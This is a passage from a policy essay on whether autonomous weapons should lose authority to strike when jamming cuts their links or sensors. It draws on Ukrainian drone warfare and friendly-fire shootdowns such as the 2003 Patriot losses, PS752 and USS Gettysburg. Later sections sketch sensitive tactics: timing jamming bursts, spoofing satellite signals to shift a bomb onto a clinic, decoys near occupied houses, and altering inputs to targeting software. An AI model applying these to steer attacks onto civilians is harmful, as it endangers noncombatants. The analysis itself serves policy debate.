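The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it on 24 July. It is unclear whether the department has since met the deadline, or whether a new version would restore a rule for lost links. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes a new command meant to bring together the military's drone efforts. The Pentagon wants it to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. The article does not mention a revised directive, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

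NSPM-11 gives the drafters a reason to address jamming. CSIS describes it as requiring AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. Nobody can do either in real time for a drone with no link. The drafters could require the drone to stop selecting targets until it regains its link. They could instead treat limits set before launch as enough control, which would fit Horowitz's view of human judgment.

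CSIS wants the directive to cover software that assigns targets to many weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Unlike the 2012 rule, a revised rule would then need to specify whether a drone may finish its attack on a tank if jamming cuts its link to the command software that assigned the target, and whether a person must have approved the assignment first.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

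The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty with stricter limits. Its 2021 position would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and effective human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

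These recommendations contain no separate rule for jamming, but they suggest that a weapon's authority to engage should shrink when it is jammed. If a weapon becomes unpredictable when its sensors degrade, the first prohibition could apply. If jamming cuts off the operator supervising the weapon, that person can no longer intervene in time. A designer could make the weapon deactivate itself in that case, although the recommendations don't require this whenever a link fails.

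In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that also considered a treaty necessary. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security wrote in July that the core goals remained unmet, partly because countries disagreed about definitions.

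The talks have produced at least one direct reference to deceptive signals. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reports that a group of government experts agreed on guiding principles in 2018. Under one of them, countries that acquire or develop these weapons should consider safeguards such as "cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing". The principle covers protection against spoofing, but not whether the weapon should hold its fire after that protection fails.

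In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed draft articles that used the new American definition of an autonomous weapon. The draft requires precautions that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, and puts responsibility on human operators and commanders. Jamming would be one of those circumstances, so the draft, much like existing law, leaves unsettled whether an attacker who can't check a target may check less or has to wait.

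In a 2018 paper for the talks, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it would consider unacceptable. One was that nobody could terminate the weapon once it had started. A munition might have this feature if it keeps attacking after jamming cuts its only abort channel. But readers usually take China's definition to require all five features, including an ability to evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations, so most jammed munitions would fall outside it.

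Russia, like Israel and the United States, rejects the idea of meaningful human control, according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Just Security describes as able to operate where jamming prevents radio control. Its software can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

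## The argument that jamming would create safe zones

If a weapon has to hold its fire whenever its link, sensors or navigation fail, an enemy has a reason to make them fail. Oktenli, who wants a weapon's permissions to shrink as its evidence fails, raises this as the obvious objection in the Modern War Institute essay: an enemy who knows the rule "will jam continuously and create sanctuary". Written out in full, the safe-zone argument has four premises and two conclusions:

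1. The enemy can learn that a weapon loses permission to engage when its evidence degrades.
2. The enemy can cause that degradation at a bearable cost.
3. The weapon then loses permission to engage.
4. Nothing else can strike the target that the jamming protects.
5. The rule therefore gives the enemy protection wherever it jams.
6. So authority to engage should not shrink.

Suppose a rocket launcher parks beside a jammer. The loitering munition overhead loses its datalink and satellite fix, so its software no longer permits a strike. The launcher fires on a town and drives away, and its crew brings the jammer again the next day because it protected the launcher.

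The last step also depends on the premise that this protection does more harm than the mistakes the rule prevents. Many limits on force protect some enemy forces. A no-fire area around a hospital protects a launcher crew hiding within that area, yet armies still draw such areas. Supporters of the safe-zone argument can reply that a crew can carry a jammer in a backpack and be protected wherever it goes, whereas the area around a hospital is fixed.

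### Who makes the argument

Few writers discuss permission rules this closely. Most of the published debate is about whether a person must approve each strike.

*Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (Swope, 2024) comes close to making the full argument. Swope, a space and security specialist at CSIS, writes that soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can survive and win, but remotely operated machines that lose contact "do not work". Swope therefore argues that the United States should build drones that can fight without human direction. Swope also expects Russia and China to jam more freely once they have such weapons, because they will no longer need the radio spectrum for the tactical fight. Jamming would then interfere less with their own operations, as the second premise requires.

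In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the war in Ukraine. Goncharuk argues that if a force can't rely on a datalink or satellite navigation, its only option is to give the machine enough onboard intelligence to operate alone. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Michael Carey, who works on AI governance, agrees with part of this in an article for the Lieber Institute. Approving every strike requires a communications link, time and an operator's attention, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. But Carey would still restrict a drone's authority for other reasons. It should not operate autonomously in an area if its position is too uncertain for that area, and it should switch to its most restrictive mode when its approved time window runs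 out.

All three focus mainly on the datalink. Their argument is strongest there, because a munition without a datalink may still have an excellent view of its target. It is much weaker when smoke blocks the camera, because better software can't recover what the camera didn't capture.

### What jamming has stopped in Ukraine

There is no reliable count of the drones that jamming alone has stopped. The best-known figure comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a survey of the fighting in 2024 by RUSI, a London defence think tank. It estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video feed, failed to reach their targets. That includes failures from faults, weather and pilot error, so jamming accounts for a smaller share.

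Better figures exist for GMLRS, the satellite-guided rockets that Ukraine fires from American launchers. Ukraine's armed forces gave RUSI researchers the share that hit their targets, which Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports:

| Period | Share of GMLRS rockets that hit |
|---|---|
| 2022 | nearly 70% |
| 2023–24 | around 30% |
| 2025 | often about 8% |

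Russian air defences shot down some of those rockets, but electronic warfare played a significant part, particularly near the front. There is therefore good support, at least for satellite navigation and radio links, for the premise that an enemy can degrade the information a weapon relies on without unsustainable effort or expense.

By the same numbers, a rule may add little to the protection that the enemy already gets from jamming, which it would do anyway. Suppose a battery fires ten rockets at a depot. About seven would hit at the 2022 rate, compared with an average of 0.8 at the 2025 rate. Jamming and interception already prevent about six hits, so an order not to fire under those conditions would prevent only the remaining 0.8.

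A military loses much more from a rule against firing under jamming when the weapon can still hit what it aims at. A drone with a good camera and a broken link can often do this, and engineers on both sides have worked on this case.

### How both sides answered

One answer to jamming was to replace the drone's radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, which radio jammers can't block. Russian forces began to use these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The US Navy has since included them in electronic warfare exercises, according to War on the Rocks. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. But the operator can still see the video and decide whether to strike, so the force doesn't have to give the software more authority to overcome the jamming.

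The more common response to jamming is terminal guidance, or "last mile" autonomy, in which the software locks on to a target the operator has picked and flies the last stretch by itself. Jamming is usually strongest close to the target, so the software takes over where the link to the operator is most likely to fail. Carey writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact.

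Terminal guidance is widely used, but it is harder to establish how well it works. Many of the published claims come from companies that sell it. For example, the maker of a module that Wood and colleagues cite says it enables precise targeting even when communication is lost. According to The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat, Ukraine intended half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some form of AI guidance, up from less than one per cent. That is a purchasing goal, and "some form" could mean anything from steadier flight to automatic attack.

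Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how these functions can be combined. Just Security describes quadcopters that could adjust their path after losing the pilot's signal and rank targets by computer vision. Operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

### Drones that may choose their own targets

Russia's V2U would go further, because its software reportedly chooses the target. Ukrainian intelligence is the source for both the date of its first use, February 2025, and the description of it as autonomous. Ukraine can examine captured drones, but it also has reasons to emphasise the threat. Outside analysts haven't settled how much the V2U does alone. One CSIS paper says both that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

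The evidence is better for a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signal, and the group of about six was not transmitting. They contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia doesn't sell these computers in Russia but that they are available there through resale.

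The computer was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course. The specialists said its code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it picked out something to hit, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

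The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The account of how it picked its target depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. The published photographs show other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the three people.

Ukraine may have run a similar test two years earlier, near Bakhmut. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions with no link to an operator and hit two soldiers and a truck. According to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, his statements are the only evidence of the attack. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. But the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukrainian forces are testing systems in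 occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

Jamming a datalink has no effect on a drone that doesn't use one, and a drone that navigates by images of the ground depends less on satellites. Radio jamming would therefore give an enemy little protection from such a weapon. But the drone's operators couldn't call it off if people took shelter nearby, and without a link or a recovered recording, an army may never find out what its drone saw. Meduza reports that machine vision had been in use at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. Both sides have therefore mainly responded to jamming with more limited autonomy, in which the weapon completes an attack that a person has decided on.

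### USS Stark and Tower 22

Holding fire can get people killed, and two attacks on American forces are natural examples. Neither attack depended on enemy jamming, but in both, defenders failed to shoot at something that was about to hit them.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The missiles killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back.

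The US Navy's formal investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement allowed the crew to warn the aircraft and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend the ship without taking the first hit. The crew knew about the jet well before it attacked. But Iraqi aircraft often flew through the area, the Americans did not regard Iraq as an enemy, and the officers on watch were slow to treat this one as a threat. The ship's automatic close-in gun was still in standby when the missiles arrived.

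The ship's radars also failed to detect the missiles, and a lookout gave the first warning seconds before impact. Even so, the investigators mainly blamed the captain and the watch team for not preparing to defend the ship against an aircraft they could see. The crew did not use the authority it already had, so wider authority would not have helped.

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The first press reports, citing US officials, said the defenders may have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. If so, uncertainty about the drone's identity may have led to the deaths. Within days, however, the Washington Post reported an early military assessment that the defenders had probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew low.

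Poor sensing was the problem on either account. If nobody saw the drone, nobody decided to hold fire, and a more permissive rule would have changed nothing. If the defenders mistook it for their own, a rule that let them shoot at any unidentified drone might have saved the three soldiers, but it would also sometimes destroy an American drone. That is a minor loss when the aircraft has no crew, but mistakenly shooting down a returning helicopter could kill the people aboard.

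So neither case is good evidence that reducing engagement authority leads to more deaths, but both show how little time a defender may have. An Exocet flies at about 300 metres per second, and the Iraqi pilot fired the first missile from roughly 40 kilometres away, which left the Stark a little over two minutes.

### Whether the enemy can learn the rule, and what jamming costs

An enemy can probably learn a permission rule by trial and error. If drones keep turning back from one valley and attacking in the next, the crews below will notice, even if they don't know why. Whether a drone turns back under a rule or crashes for lack of a signal, they will conclude that the jammer works. This is why Oktenli replies that the enemy "is already attacking" sensors, timing, navigation and links. The reply is fair but incomplete. The enemy might give up jamming a weapon that can resist it, but a rule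 that makes the weapon stop anyway would give the enemy a reason to continue.

The cost of jamming depends on what the enemy has to block. Goncharuk writes that devices for disrupting GPS sell for a few dozen dollars. These devices don't affect cameras, and blocking every communication link is much harder. Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026) reports that the unit playing the enemy in US Army exercises has backpack jammers and copies of powerful Russian-derived systems, yet its officers call complete denial of communications elusive. Units switch to backup channels, and a new satellite radio for battalion headquarters and above is particularly hard to jam. A small drone has fewer alternatives than a battalion headquarters, so this evidence applies only partly to drones.

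A person may be able to keep making the decision over a link with very little bandwidth. In C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018), Paul Scharre discusses a Pentagon research programme that assumed no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. Scharre thought this could carry a snapshot of a military object every two seconds. Each picture could then be about 12 kilobytes, which is blurry but much better than nothing. A jammer would have to reduce the link's capacity below even this level to remove the operator from the decision.

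Jamming can become far cheaper if permission to strike returns slowly after the signal clears. Oktenli wants permissions to be withdrawn at once when evidence fails and restored only after good evidence has lasted for some time, but also notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. If the software required 30 seconds of clean signal before restoring permission to strike, a one-second burst every 30 seconds would keep the munition barred indefinitely, even though the transmitter would be silent about 97 per cent of the time. Slow recovery protects against mistakes after a brief clean interval, but it also strengthens the argument that jamming would create safe zones.

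### Attacking the jammer

A jammer has to transmit, so anyone with the right receivers can look for the source. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction of the signal, and lines drawn in those directions cross near the transmitter. A missile can also steer itself towards the strongest signal. Swope wrote in 2024 that Ukrainian forces "seem to be" using munitions that home in on jamming equipment.

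This reply has an advantage over simply keeping the munition's permissions. Jamming weakens the evidence about the launcher but provides evidence about the jammer, which is usually a lawful target in war. A commander could therefore let the munition's permission to strike the launcher lapse while still allowing another weapon to attack transmitters of a known military type. An enemy that jams to protect the launcher would then expose the jammer and its crew to attack.

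Finding a jammer takes time and precision, though. From 10 kilometres away, a one-degree error in direction puts the estimated position off by about 175 metres, which is close enough to send a scout but not to bomb a street. Jamming in short bursts gives the receivers less signal to measure. An enemy can also scatter dozens of cheap transmitters and let the other side spend expensive missiles on them, or put a powerful one far behind the front, out of reach of the unit it is jamming. Attacks on jammers work best against large, costly equipment that the enemy can't easily replace.

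### What jamming costs its user

Strong jamming across many frequencies also blocks the jamming side's own radios. This restrains its use in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most of them need a link. A commander who jams everything over a valley to protect one launcher may ground every friendly drone there.

The risk of disrupting its own systems restrains an army's jamming less than it might seem. The army can leave gaps in the frequencies it jams, agree on times for its own flights, or use fibre-optic drones under its own interference. Swope's prediction about Russia and China also weakens the restraint, because a side whose weapons don't need radio can jam as much as it likes.

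Even those weapons depend on navigation. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that a more autonomous platform relies less on its communications link but more on its navigation, and fails when jamming disrupts that navigation. Terrain pictures like those in the Zaporizhzhia drone are one way around the problem, but they are less useful over the sea or in fog. An army that jams satellite navigation across a whole region may therefore still make its own autonomous weapons less effective. Letting a weapon keep its full authority when its link fails does not help if the weapon cannot work out its position.

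### Sensors that still work

The argument assumes that jamming removes a weapon's permission to engage, which is true under a crude rule, such as one that bars all strikes whenever anything fails. Oktenli proposes a narrower rule, under which a weapon loses "only the permissions whose evidentiary premises have failed". A munition that has lost satellite navigation but recognises a bridge, a bend in the river and a launcher beside it may still have good evidence of both its location and its target. The weapon could still be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need outside confirmation for others.

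This greatly weakens the safe-zone argument. Letting a jammed weapon keep its authority to engage helps most when its remaining evidence is good, and a well-made rule need not remove authority in those cases. The rule does remove it when the evidence is poor, but then the strike would often have missed or hit the wrong thing. To be safe from the munition, the enemy would have to defeat its camera as well as its radio, using smoke, nets or decoys that work on a particular sensor, which is possible but costs more than a backpack jammer.

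Oktenli's sharper reply is that full authority under degraded evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good objection to letting a munition strike a target its sensors don't show clearly, but it doesn't answer Swope's concern about a munition that has a clear view of its target and has only lost contact with its operator. The doubt in that case is whether the commander still wants the attack. A rule that always requires a working link would give the enemy real protection while improving safety only modestly. Such a rule seems unjustified for a parked launcher in an empty field when the order is ten minutes old, but it may be justified for a vehicle on a public road.

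### Tracking without striking

A munition that is not authorized to strike can still follow the launcher, if its designers planned for that, and report the launcher's movements to someone who is authorized to attack it. The launcher's crew is then safe from that munition for the moment, but not hidden. They have to keep moving, or keep jamming and risk giving away their position.

The jamming may also block the report. A munition that has to fly 10 kilometres to get out of the jamming takes six minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, and a mobile launcher can be several kilometres away by the time a battery fires at its old position. A second drone could stay with the launcher while the first carries the message, or the munition could signal by laser to an aircraft overhead. Supporters of shrinking authority should count the delay and the extra equipment as drawbacks of the rule.

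Reporting also helps only if somebody else can strike. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that the more Russia concentrates on countering Ukrainian drones, the less it can train and equip its forces to counter NATO's traditional strengths. An ordinary artillery shell has no datalink to jam, and an air force can send a crewed aircraft whose pilot looks at the target. When an army has those options, jamming that stops a drone delays an attack more than it prevents one.

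The alternatives can also run short or be jammed. Militarnyi reports that destroying a single Russian air defence radar may take up to ten long-range American ATACMS missiles. An unguided shell is not obviously safer for civilians than a munition with a clear camera view but no data link, so a rule that merely replaces the munition with the shell could put civilians at greater risk.

### Where the argument survives

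Finding a jammer, waiting for a backup channel, moving out of the jammed area and calling in artillery all take minutes or longer. A ship has 50 seconds to stop a missile that is 15 kilometres away and closing at 300 metres per second. If the ship's gun needs approval from headquarters and jamming cuts the link, the missile will hit before the link can be restored, even if the ship tracks the missile accurately throughout.

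A law that required a person to approve every shot could have the same effect. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to kill. Such a law could exempt defensive systems that have only seconds to act. The exemption is easiest to justify for fast missiles, because little else flies low and straight at a warship at that speed. Defenders still need a working sensor to show what is coming, and Patriot batteries' downing of friendly aircraft in 2003 is a warning about relying on software to identify it. The exemption is harder to justify for slow drones, because a friendly drone returning home can look the same as an enemy one.

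The argument also holds for forces with no other means of attack. A Ukrainian commander cited by Carey describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. A Ukrainian platoon short of shells can't send a scout across that zone to check on a launcher, and it can't expect air support. If its drones have to turn back whenever they lose their link, jamming does make the launcher safe from that platoon.

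Even then, the platoon's problem is usually losing the link to the drone. It can use a fibre-optic drone, or select the launcher on the screen and let the software finish the attack when the signal is lost. The drone needs to choose a target on its own only when the link fails before anyone has seen the launcher. The case for allowing this is strongest when the launcher is about to fire on a town and the ground around it is empty, and much weaker when the drone has to search a road that buses also use.

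## The argument that wider authority rewards attacks on sensors

A drone that keeps searching a road after it loses its link may hit a bus instead of a launcher. The enemy who jammed it has then saved the launcher and also made the other side kill civilians. The reward argument says that this gives enemies a second reason to attack sensors, links and navigation:

1. At any given level of authority, poorer evidence produces more wrong engagements.
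2. Wrong engagements benefit the enemy.
3. The enemy can make the evidence poorer.
4. If authority stays the same or grows when evidence fails, attacks on sensors therefore bring the enemy a second benefit, besides making weapons less effective.
5. So authority to engage should shrink.

Oktenli argues in the Modern War Institute essay that full authority under degraded evidence only "converts uncertainty into permission." This is close to the first premise, but the claim about incentives also depends on the other two.

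Oktenli also replied that enemies already attack sensors, which weakens the reward argument too. An enemy that will jam a valley anyway to protect its launchers can't jam it much more to cause a few mistakes, though the same jamming does more harm if the weapons above the valley remain free to fire. The extra incentive matters mainly for an enemy that has been holding back, perhaps because jamming disrupts its own radios.

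### Keeping authority and widening it

The argument is stronger against widening a crew's authority because its sensors have failed than against leaving that authority unchanged. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft return through a sector, and one normally fails to answer the electronic identification challenge (IFF). Jamming then blocks half of the replies, so about 50 aircraft are silent. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at all the silent aircraft. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at tracks that its radar matches to an enemy type. Suppose the radar wrongly matches one friendly aircraft in 1,000 to an enemy type.

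| Order before the jamming | Order during the jamming | Friendly aircraft exposed before | Friendly aircraft exposed during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tight | Weapons tight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weapons free | Weapons free | 1 | about 50 |
| Weapons tight | Weapons free | 0.1 | about 50 |

The first premise is false for a crew that stays at weapons tight, provided the jamming doesn't also degrade the radar's ability to recognise aircraft types, but it is true when the rules allow a crew to fire because an aircraft gives no sign of being friendly. Changing the order from weapons tight to weapons free causes the largest increase, because the crew gains permission to shoot at silent aircraft while jamming is preventing aircraft from responding.

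Letting a munition choose its own targets once its link fails also lets anyone who can break the link, including the enemy, decide when it gets that authority. Jamming could backfire on the enemy, though, because a munition with a clear camera view might find and attack more launchers on its own than its operator would have approved.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In the better documented case, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March.

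The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery lacked the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

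The crew was operating autonomously. Its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. It had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

British investigators found that the crew had followed rules that were not strict enough. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The lack of an IFF reply also counted as a sign of a missile, so the Tornado's silent transponder both removed the proof that it was friendly and helped to classify it as hostile.

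Less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy fighter that a Patriot battery mistook for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. But it found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that the Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had caused some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft to atrophy.

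This record looks worse when compared with the number of targets Patriots fired at than with the number of coalition flights. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights, but the Board counted only nine engagements of enemy missiles, so nearly one in five Patriot targets was friendly.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 about five minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenders expected retaliation. Binnie identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*.

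The unit's radar was misaligned after a recent move, by 107 degrees according to Iran's first report and 105 according to its final report. As a result, the unit mistook an airliner climbing away from the airport for a hostile aircraft or missile heading for the city. The air defence coordination centre had cleared the flight to depart, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), but communication between the centre and the unit broke down.

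The operator fired without the centre's approval, which the rules required. This makes PS752 an awkward example for the reward argument, because its supporters want units to lose the authority to engage when they cannot get approval, and this unit already did under the rules. The launcher could still fire, so the restriction depended on the obedience of an operator who believed that a missile was coming.

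A Canadian forensic team questioned how isolated the unit had been, concluding in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that it had very likely been in touch with its command several times about earlier departures, and that such a large radar misalignment should have been obvious to the command. If so, somebody could have caught the error before the critical call failed.

### USS Gettysburg

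Besides the failed data network, USS Gettysburg had a faulty IFF system on the night in December 2024 when the cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The system had been unreliable for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was malfunctioning. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

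Observers on the cruiser Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets still in the air appeared as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier group, and its captain decided to shoot. The ship fired two SM-2 missiles. The first destroyed a jet after its two aviators had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

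It is hard to say how much of this was due to poor evidence. Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong even on the information he had at the time. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, weak checking by other crew members and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention the faulty equipment. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. A well-trained crew might have held its fire with the same information on its screens.

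### The Iran war of 2026

The United States has lost at least four fighters to friendly fire in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). Three were F-15Es lost over Kuwait at the start of March. All six people aboard ejected and survived.

Early reports blamed ground-based air defences, but Rogoway (2026), in The War Zone, relays a Wall Street Journal account that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles as Iranian drones entered the country's airspace. A congressional tally from May, covered in Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), also names a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The October update, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no further cause.

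The fourth was an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but the full investigation is still open (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

These accounts don't describe what the pilots who fired could see, what orders they had, or whether anything was jamming them. The losses may turn out to support the first premise, but for now they aren't evidence either way.

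### From accidents to jamming

None of the investigations into the Patriot, PS752 or Gettysburg losses blamed enemy jamming, but the losses still show how a crew that is able to fire can shoot down the wrong aircraft when its information is missing or wrong. A transponder without power looks the same on a screen as one whose replies are jammed, so the loss of the Tornado is a fair guide to how jammed IFF could mislead a crew working under the same rules.

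The investigations are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew with unreliable information waits, or shoots and turns out to be right. Several of the faults, such as missing codes and a misaligned radar, were also ones an enemy could hardly cause from a distance.

The enemy did influence whether the crews expected an attack. The Gettysburg's crew was dealing with a Houthi response that had come sooner than expected, and the Kuwaiti pilot was reportedly facing drones. If expectation matters this much, an enemy that wants its opponents to shoot each other might achieve more by sending a few cheap drones than by jamming their sensors. Mistakes would then be easier to provoke than the reward argument assumes, but sensors would be less central to that argument.

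Expectation can even make separate sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, as smoke drifted up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A rule that allowed fire whenever three sources agreed would have allowed that shot.

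### Whether mistakes help the enemy

When a force destroys its own aircraft by friendly fire, the enemy gains without losing anything. The enemy may gain again if pilots start to avoid the areas that their own side defends.

Civilian deaths help the enemy less reliably. Iran's opponents had no part in shooting down Flight PS752, but the shootdown set off protests against the Iranian government. If the dead are the enemy's own citizens, its leaders may gain propaganda but still lose people they want to protect. The benefit is probably greatest when a weapon kills civilians in a country that hosts the attacker's bases. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed deliberate efforts to cause such incidents, according to his office.

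Escalation is the weakest of the supposed benefits. A militia that hopes to draw two larger powers into a war might welcome a missile that lands across a border, but a government that is already losing a limited war usually would not. The second premise therefore depends on the enemy, and a commander can't assume that every enemy would spend resources to cause mistakes.

### Inducing and steering a mistake

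The clearest modern allegation that one side deliberately caused the other to fire on the wrong target comes from Syria. On 17 September 2018, Syrian air defenders firing at Israeli jets shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 15 people aboard. Russia's defence ministry accused the Israeli pilots of using the larger aircraft as cover. Israel denied this and blamed indiscriminate Syrian fire. President Putin at first called the shootdown a chain of tragic accidents. The alleged method relied on the position of a friendly aircraft and did not require jamming.

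An older case is better established. In December 1944, German commandos in American uniforms slipped behind American lines to seize bridges and spread confusion. Nervous American soldiers then shot some of their own men. The Germans had made such mistakes more likely, probably as a by-product of their plan, but could not choose who would be shot.

Jamming has the same limitation. It can blind an IFF interrogator or leave a bomb to drift on its inertial sensors, but the jammer's crew doesn't decide which aircraft the battery fires at or which way the bomb drifts. Spoofing sometimes lets the enemy choose. Suppose a bomb is steering to the coordinates of a launcher parked 400 metres east of a clinic. The enemy sends a false satellite signal that makes the bomb's receiver report a position 400 metres too far east, so when the bomb seems to be over the launcher, it is over the clinic. The enemy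 parked the launcher, so it knows the distance and direction it needs.

In practice, it is hard to use false satellite signals to send a drone into a chosen building. The false position has to drift slowly enough that the inertial sensors don't reveal it. Military receivers also use encrypted signals that an outsider can't easily imitate, though an attacker can rebroadcast genuine ones with a delay. A camera that checks for a launcher before impact would probably prevent the strike. Sending a drone off course is much easier. Ukraine has reportedly done this to Russian Shahed attack drones with false satellite signals, and some strayed into Belarus.

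Decoys can steer an attack without interfering with navigation. During the Second World War, Britain lit fires in open country to imitate burning cities, which drew German bombs away from people. An enemy could instead draw an attack toward people by placing a heat source that imitates an engine beside an occupied house.

Attackers may also be able to exploit image-recognition software. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that fairly small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can substantially change its outputs. An attacker who had captured a copy of the software could look for changes that make it label a bus as a launcher. But Chapa was describing how these systems fail, and an enemy may find it hard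 to control a system that fails unpredictably.

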